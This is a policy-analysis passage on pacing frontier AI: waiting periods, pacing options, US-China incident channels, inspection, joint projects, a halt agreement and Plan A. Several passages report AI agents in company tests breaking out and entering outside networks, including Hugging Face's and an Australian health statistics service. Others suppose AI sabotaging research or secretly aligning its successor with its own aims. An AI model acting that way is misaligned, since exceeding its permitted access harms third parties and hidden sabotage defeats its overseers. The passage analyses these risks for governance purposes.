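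A licence, even an informal one, can hold back every American developer at once, which no pledge can. But rivals will only relax if they know that the same rule applies to all of them. While the framework is secret, a company told to wait cannot tell whether its competitor has to wait as well. According to Conner, nobody outside knows which models the framework covers or who may see it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Tillipman would publish the standard itself but keep the test questions secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

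### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed making some of this law. His essay, the sequel to his September call for a slowdown, sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance.
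5. Government and industry pace the frontier as a whole.

The outline also includes government power to block risky training. It does not call for a general pause, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions. States should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei does not think liability alone would be enough.

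The speed limit is the most specific of the proposals. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise, which covers every model that "advances the frontier". It only bars using the model in research to make future models more capable, so Anthropic can still use it for safety research during those two weeks.

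Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right if the lead is three months, since the delay would use up nearly half of it. But unlike a waiting period that applies to every model, a single delay does not slow later ones.

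Anthropic may think it could give up roughly 14 days alone, and 60 to 90 if its rivals had to do the same. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the 14 days to cost the company much.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

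Suppose one generation of models takes 120 days to produce the next. Without a wait, there are about 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120). If the full wait is added to each generation, Anthropic's promised 14 days would reduce this to 2.7 (365 ÷ 134), slowing progress by about 10%. The proposed law's wait, taken as 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would reduce it to 1.9 (365 ÷ 195), slowing progress by about 38%.

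In practice, the wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Each day of waiting loses half a day's work if the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does, and a sixth of a day's work if it makes research 20% faster. The table shows generations per year in each case.

| Wait | Research stops during the wait | New model doubles research speed | New model raises research speed by 20% |
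|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 75 days | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The same rule therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last at AI research, and much more when a model is a large improvement. This makes the comparison with a control rod apt, but it also means that a 75-day wait might cut the pace by less than 10% in ordinary times.

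Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar conclusion using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how fast AI could improve itself. They calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying ASI by a year would require a wait of about 174 days for every AI model.

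Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. Häggström thinks the driver should stop the car. The arithmetic above gives a speed of about 81 if research stops during the wait and 88 if each new model raises research speed by 20%, so 85 is a fair figure. A 75-day wait would reduce the speed to between 55 and 82, depending on the same assumption.

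### Four ways to pace American companies

In August, the AI Futures Project considered stronger rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears. It describes four options, which the team worked out in about a week and calls tentative.

| Option | What the law would require | Main difficulty |
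|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement in the best models, including internal ones | It is only a stopgap |
| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work that the company publishes | Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger |
| Older models for research | Companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months | Auditors must tell AI research from other work |
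| Maximum risk | Companies keep their risk, as judged by outside assessors, below a limit | The judgements are subjective |

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest rule, then move to either the second or the third option, which are better but harder to run. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away, a government could skip the pause. They think the United States could order companies to slow down now with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective.

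With the shares in the table, a company would have only 5% of its computing power left for private research and training. Under the formula that Tadepalli used to explain Anthropic's acceleration, a company that had previously spent 50% on these would progress about 65% more slowly with the same amount of labour. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% share, so it would gain little by hiding commercial research there, and auditors would not have to decide whether each project really concerned safety.

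The third option works like Amodei's waiting period but is much stricter. If a generation takes 120 days, a nine-month rule would leave researchers with AI that was at least two generations old. It would also postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or secretly align the next model with its own aims.

Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the best option in principle, because it rewards anything that makes AI safer. A company might choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient if doing so lowered the assessed risk. However, their example limit, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, would allow a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). A hostile or incompetent government could also misuse risk assessments more easily than it could misuse a rule about shares of computing power.

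### Who should set the pace

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests, often by burdening smaller rivals. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this charge. The charge is plausible for rules with fixed costs. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on audits, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

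The charge fits the waiting period less well. Only companies with frontier models would have to wait, and smaller developers could use the time to catch up. The stricter state laws and continued liability that Amodei supports would also expose Anthropic to more risk. Congress could reduce the remaining danger by exempting small developers from the expensive rules. The current arrangement also risks favouritism, since officials can decide in private whose model to delay.

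Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that AI companies should not be setting their own pace. The events of 2026 give this objection some support, since Anthropic chose its own 14-day wait and can withdraw it. Mowshowitz argues that even the best company's standards are far too low, so getting others to copy them would not make AI safe. Amodei could reply that he is asking for laws, and that a voluntary wait is better than nothing until Congress passes one. This is fair as long as the company does not use its pledge as a reason to delay the law.

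Trump's main objection to stricter rules has been that China would gain. When he put off the May draft, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. If that lead were six months and China did not slow down, a delay of 126 days would use up about 70% of it. Lifland and colleagues reply that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The rules would slow China in this way only to the extent that its progress depends on American work. Amodei adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and supports three bills to do so, including one on chip security.

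These replies make a modest slowdown easier to defend than a long one. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so one country's rules probably cannot be enough. It proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

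Rules tied to a model's release have a different gap, because they miss models that a company keeps for itself. The review in the June order starts from a planned release to trusted partners, so it would not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research. A release rule could even give a company a reason to keep its strongest model private and use it to build the next one while competitors waited for approval.

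Release is an attractive trigger for legal requirements because everyone can see it. A rule about internal use, such as a waiting period, needs someone inside the company who can tell when training ended and what the model has done since. The accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, and Amodei's fourth principle and all four of the AI Futures Project's options apply to internal models. But a company could still argue about when a model is finished. If it kept training the model for another month while using early versions for research, the 14 days would not yet have begun.

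## Agreements and institutions between states

A national waiting period applies only within one country. If the United States made its companies wait 75 days before using each new model for research, a Chinese company could spend those days catching up. The two governments could agree to the same wait, but each would need its own reasons to comply.

Most proposals for international AI bodies are modeled on older institutions in climate science, nuclear energy, physics or satellites. The table groups the proposals by the problem they address.

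| Problem | Remedy | Members | Main powers | Effect on a state's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments disagree about the danger | Scientific panel | As many states as possible | Publishes assessments | A state that sees more danger has less reason to race |
| A government may mistake an accident for an attack | Incident channel | The leading AI states | Passes on warnings | Less reason to retaliate before the facts are known |
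| Nobody knows whether a rival is cheating | Inspectorate | Every state with many advanced chips | Visits sites, counts chips, reports breaches | Cheating brings a response before it pays |
| The winner takes everything | Joint project | States that contribute money, chips or staff | Builds and owns the best AI | Coming second costs less |
| Further progress may be too dangerous | Halt | Eventually nearly all states | Bans some training and research, and punishes breaches | Racing brings sanctions or worse |

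### Shared facts

In a resolution of August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can bind a state. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence about AI. The summaries should inform policy without recommending any, and they do not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the evidence. The resolution scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

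A panel could still change what states do. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two evenly matched states, C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the gain from winning safely. Suppose the United States believes C is 1 and China believes it is 4. The United States then does better by racing whether or not China races. China would prefer a joint pause but does better by racing if the United States races, so both race. If the panel persuaded the United States that C was 2, each state would prefer to pause if the other did. Convincing one government would therefore make a joint pause possible, though each state would still need to trust the other.

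Governments can also accept a panel's findings and carry on as before. The UN's climate panel has reported since 1990, and global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. Scientific evidence had more effect on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments tightened several times as scientists reported new findings. But industry also found substitutes that made it cheap to stop using those chemicals, so shared facts probably help most when acting on them is not expensive.

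A yearly report is slow for a field in which one company may have doubled its pace in a year. National AI safety institutes can measure new models faster. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of these institutes in November 2024, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests. The United States was a founding member but China was not, so the network is a poor source of measurements for a deal between the two. It also cannot make a company hand over a model.

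### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that they held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

China's official summary of that visit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), devotes one of its eight points to AI. The two sides agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

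The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical to the Chinese one but calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters for a telephone line, but it would matter in a treaty, because a ban on developing "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot if the term is used as Trump uses it, and no existing system if it has its usual meaning.

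A direct channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents in an American company's test broke out and entered a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's, China's defenders would see an attack from American computers. Washington could call to explain that it was an accident, but a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. The explanation would be more believable if it came with logs of what the agents did, or if it arrived before China had noticed the intrusion, since a deliberate attacker would normally keep quiet.

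An early warning between governments depends on how quickly the AI company investigates. OpenAI began to investigate the attack on Hugging Face three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government could not have warned Beijing in time, even with a reliable hotline.

Neither government has publicly explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public documents do not identify who would staff it, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. It also reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Nothing published so far shows whether the United States would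 have to report a similar entry into a Chinese service.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche objects that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Cold War hotline partly answers this objection, because Washington and Moscow set it up before they agreed on definitions. The line dates from 1963, and they did not promise until 1971 to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A delay of eight years may be too long for AI.

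A government can also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Silence in a crisis would be less likely if trained staff on both sides exchanged routine messages every week, because each side would know whom to call and what to expect.

### The Shenzhen summit and the chip restrictions

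Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's September summary mentions neither subject.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200, from Nvidia's second tier of chips, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence.

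After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He said they did not discuss what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

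Bessent gave the most specific account a day later, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

| Commitment | Who announced it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | The agenda, and whether it can lead to binding rules |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Staff, threshold and response |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | What the guardrails are |
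| Humans in military decisions | Bessent | Which decisions, what counts as involvement, and how to check |

Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military operations", a much narrower promise. Shooting down an incoming drone, for example, is a military decision but hardly a major operation. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen promise adds something only if it covers more than that.

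Two rival states can easily promise to require human approval before a weapon fires, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The promise becomes harder to keep when speed decides a battle. If approval takes 30 seconds and a missile arrives in 20, a commander has a strong reason to remove that step. The other state also cannot tell from outside whether a person or a program gave the order.

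The chip restrictions slow China's progress, which makes it easier for the United States to slow down at home, but they may also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A register that begins at the factories of American suppliers would miss Chinese-made chips, and as China's production grows, Washington will have less to offer in return for inspections. A supporter of the restrictions could answer that China wants its own chip industry anyway, and that the controls are worth more as a concession if the United States still has them when serious talks begin.

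### Inspection by an international body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. If it finds a country breaking the rules, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council. A similar agency for AI would use the chip registers, site visits and computation records that the parties had agreed on.

Roussel and colleagues' model gives an idea of how strong such a body would have to be. On a scale where a safe win is worth 1, a state at C = 1 gets 0.50 if both states pause and 0.57 if it alone races. An expected penalty of more than about 0.07 would therefore remove the incentive to race alone. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, the penalty for each breach caught would have to be about 0.15. To make a state pause even while its rival raced, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.22,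 and other countries would have to impose it on both states.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI inspectorate because it mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the two most powerful countries in the field, both of which can veto any action by the Security Council. Inspections can also miss a great deal. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was checking the sites Iraq had declared.

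After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a tougher agreement in 1997, which gave inspectors wider access in the states that accepted it. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a better precedent for the great powers. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched each other destroy the weapons. Neither side had to trust an international agency or rely on the Security Council to respond to a breach.

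### Joint development and shared benefits

CERN, the European physics laboratory, began in 1954 with twelve countries that shared the cost of machines none of them wanted to buy alone. An AI version would build and study the most capable models on behalf of all its members. Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a model for a less equal arrangement. Its members invested and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system, so the United States began with a majority. A similar arrangement might suit a country that leads in AI and will not accept an equal vote.

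A joint project can reduce states' incentive to race by giving each a share of the gains. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that loses a race at C = 1 normally gets nothing, so each state races. If the loser instead received 30% of what the winner got, a joint pause would be worth 0.65 to each state, and racing alone would be worth about 0.63, so neither would gain by breaking the pause. However, states would have to trust that they would receive their shares, and a member with a majority of votes could later change them.

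Members could also learn from the joint project and then leave to race alone. CERN rarely faces this problem, because its discoveries have little direct military value. An AI project could reduce the risk by keeping its chips and finished models in places that no single member controls, and by requiring several members to approve each important use. A member that left would then take its scientists and their knowledge, but not the chips or models. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify that they had pooled their AI resources, which makes a pooling agreement one of the easier ones to check.

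An international AI project could increase the rivalry between the United States and China if it excluded China or if Beijing ran it. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate rules and standards. Such a body could offer countries without advanced AI training, models and a say in the rules. It would do little to restrain a race between the leading countries unless the United States joined, and the United States has an obvious reason not to join a body that its main rival hosts. But an agreement to limit AI would need to offer other countries something in return, and access to safe AI is the most likely option.

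### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most complete draft agreement to halt AI development. The halt would last until superintelligence could be built safely, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still make narrow systems, such as those that drive cars.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could change the rules. The council would be small so that it could react quickly. Other countries would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions from the coalition.

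Scher and colleagues want such broad membership because a narrower halt would not last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The coalition would have these powers:

1. It finds existing chips, tracks new ones and puts any large group of them under inspection.
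2. It bans the largest training runs and approves medium-sized ones, which may use only methods on an agreed list.
3. It bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier. Inspectors interview researchers, of whom only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills.
4. It withholds chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside the agreement.
5. It responds to a breach with diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally other means of disrupting the project.

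The fourth power resembles the American chip restrictions, except that Washington now uses them against the country it would need as a partner.

The agreement supports separate checks by the United States and China, so each could settle its own doubts without relying on an international agency. This arrangement is closer to the missile treaties than to the IAEA. The agreement also changes incentives, because a state that pauses no longer has to fear that its rival is racing in secret, and the rest of the coalition can be expected to act against any state that races.

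The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. A million advanced chips working together at the speed assumed earlier would perform 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the Claude models of 2026 needed, in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a breakout could be quick. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues think strict checks and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop a rogue state. One training run would also not produce superintelligence by itself, especially in a country whose researchers had spent years away from the subject.

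A state that tracks chips and watches researchers could use the same tools against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think it is smaller than the alternative, in which one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. Narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries would help limit abuse. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. It is weaker for a reader who expects AI to be only modestly superhuman for the next thirty years, because people would live under the surveillance during that time with no superintelligence for a small group to control.

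Some researchers would prefer a short pause in AI development, during which AI would work on making its successors safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, or might not be trying to solve it. They would lift a halt only under demanding conditions, which might include years of successful results in alignment research and a single development project that the whole world could monitor.

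#### What the halt assumes about AI

The draft assumes that the halt begins before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues write that if AI could already do this, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive checks. The assumption was more likely to hold when they wrote in 2025. By November 2026, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By the draft's reasoning, a halt that began today might have to restrict some uses of existing models.

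The proposed agreement also assumes that dangerous AI needs many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that rate continued, inspectors who now need to monitor groups of more than 16 chips would need to monitor single chips after about two and a half years. The agreement's ban on research is meant to prevent this. But a single idea can reduce the computation needed by as much as years of steady work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

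Political will is also missing, as Scher and colleagues admit. They propose building it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building and moving to the full halt later. The September channel would fit the first stage, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a halt.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slower race instead of a halt. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed in their July announcement that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and called it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

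The plan, which its writers call Plan A, has four main parts:

- The United States, China and the other major powers agree to a slowdown that each can verify.
- All AI research becomes public. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model, so that outsiders could check their work.
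- Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.
- States deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side knows that the other could destroy its computing power.

Each part removes a different reason to race. Public research makes it harder to hide a breakthrough. Letting others catch up means nobody has to fear a rival's growing lead, and it addresses China's complaint about plans that would keep it in second place. Rivals that stay level and move slowly should avoid the sudden shift in power that made war attractive to state A in the earlier example.

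Each state can then punish a rival that breaks the deal by attacking its computing power. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but openness gives states a reliable way to know how far a rival has progressed, which their plan lacks. Both approaches share a drawback, because computing power that a rival can easily destroy is also exposed to terrorists and mistakes.

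The leading state may not want to give up its lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that would win 95% of the time gets about 0.70 at C = 4 if it pauses while its weaker rival races. It would get only 0.50 from a safe contest between equals, so it would refuse Plan A. But a six-month lead gives a state far less than a 95% chance of winning. If the two states are about level, each gets −0.18 at C = 4 when both race, and the plan is much better for both. Whether Washington should accept therefore depends heavily on how large the American lead is.

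#### What Plan A assumes about AI

Plan A lets AI grow more capable for many years, so people would live with modestly superhuman systems for much of that time. It assumes they can control each generation well enough to study it and decide when to build the next. The halt agreement does not assume this, on the grounds that probably no one can tell in advance which model will be dangerous.

The plan also needs dangerous AI to stay expensive, because anyone could read the published methods. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Work that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which one current chip could perform in roughly seven weeks. Improvements would probably come more slowly during a slowdown, and they cannot continue at this rate forever. Still, a plan that publishes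 its research for ten years depends much more on dangerous AI staying expensive than a two-year plan does.

| | Halt agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop before AI automates AI research | Reach superintelligence slowly, in 2040 |
| Research on more capable AI | Illegal | Public |
| Companies at the frontier | None may advance it | Dozens, in several countries |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of computing power |
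| Riskiest assumption | Today's models are still safe to use freely | People can control each new generation |

The two plans treat research in opposite ways because they address different risks. Scher and colleagues worry most that better methods will make large data centres unnecessary, while Kokotajlo and colleagues worry more about secret progress inside a few companies. Both worries are reasonable, but keeping research secret to reduce the first risk increases the second.

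In *Plan A*, a follow-up on open research questions, Larsen (2026) acknowledges "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Larsen would like others to write equally detailed scenarios for competing plans, since a plan that nobody has worked through step by step may have unnoticed contradictions. On the politics, Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

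### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Nuclear history shows that enemies can limit their most valuable weapons while they remain enemies. Small agreements can come soon after a scare, though limits on the number of weapons took much longer. Within ten months of the end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the superpowers had set up a hotline and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union did not announce until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation.

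An early attempt at full international control of atomic energy failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should go first. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A halt to AI development raises the same question, because the United States would want inspections in place before it gave up its lead, while China would want assurance that the lead was not growing during the talks.

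Several features of nuclear weapons made agreement easier than it is for AI. States owned the missiles, so two governments could agree to limit them, whereas companies own most advanced AI, and hospitals, banks and schools use it every day. The superpowers could also count missiles, and a missile's destructive power changed little from one year to the next. A limit on AI training, however, allows more capable systems each time someone finds a better training method.

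Warning time differs even more. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, while a training run forbidden by the halt agreement might take only a few days.

Small violations of arms control agreements mattered little in the Cold War because each superpower had thousands of warheads and could retaliate after a surprise attack. Ten hidden missiles would not have let either side win. Slightly better secret software would not let a state win either, but a hidden AI system that can rapidly improve itself could.

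The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with nuclear energy if they agreed not to build bombs. The bargain held fairly well, although North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It worked partly because countries could use nuclear power stations without having nuclear weapons. A coalition could offer AI services in a similar bargain, but a model good enough to be an attractive reward may also be good enough to misuse. The coalition could keep the model on its own computers and give members remote access, then cut off any country that broke the rules. But a country that knew it could be cut off might prefer to build its own model.
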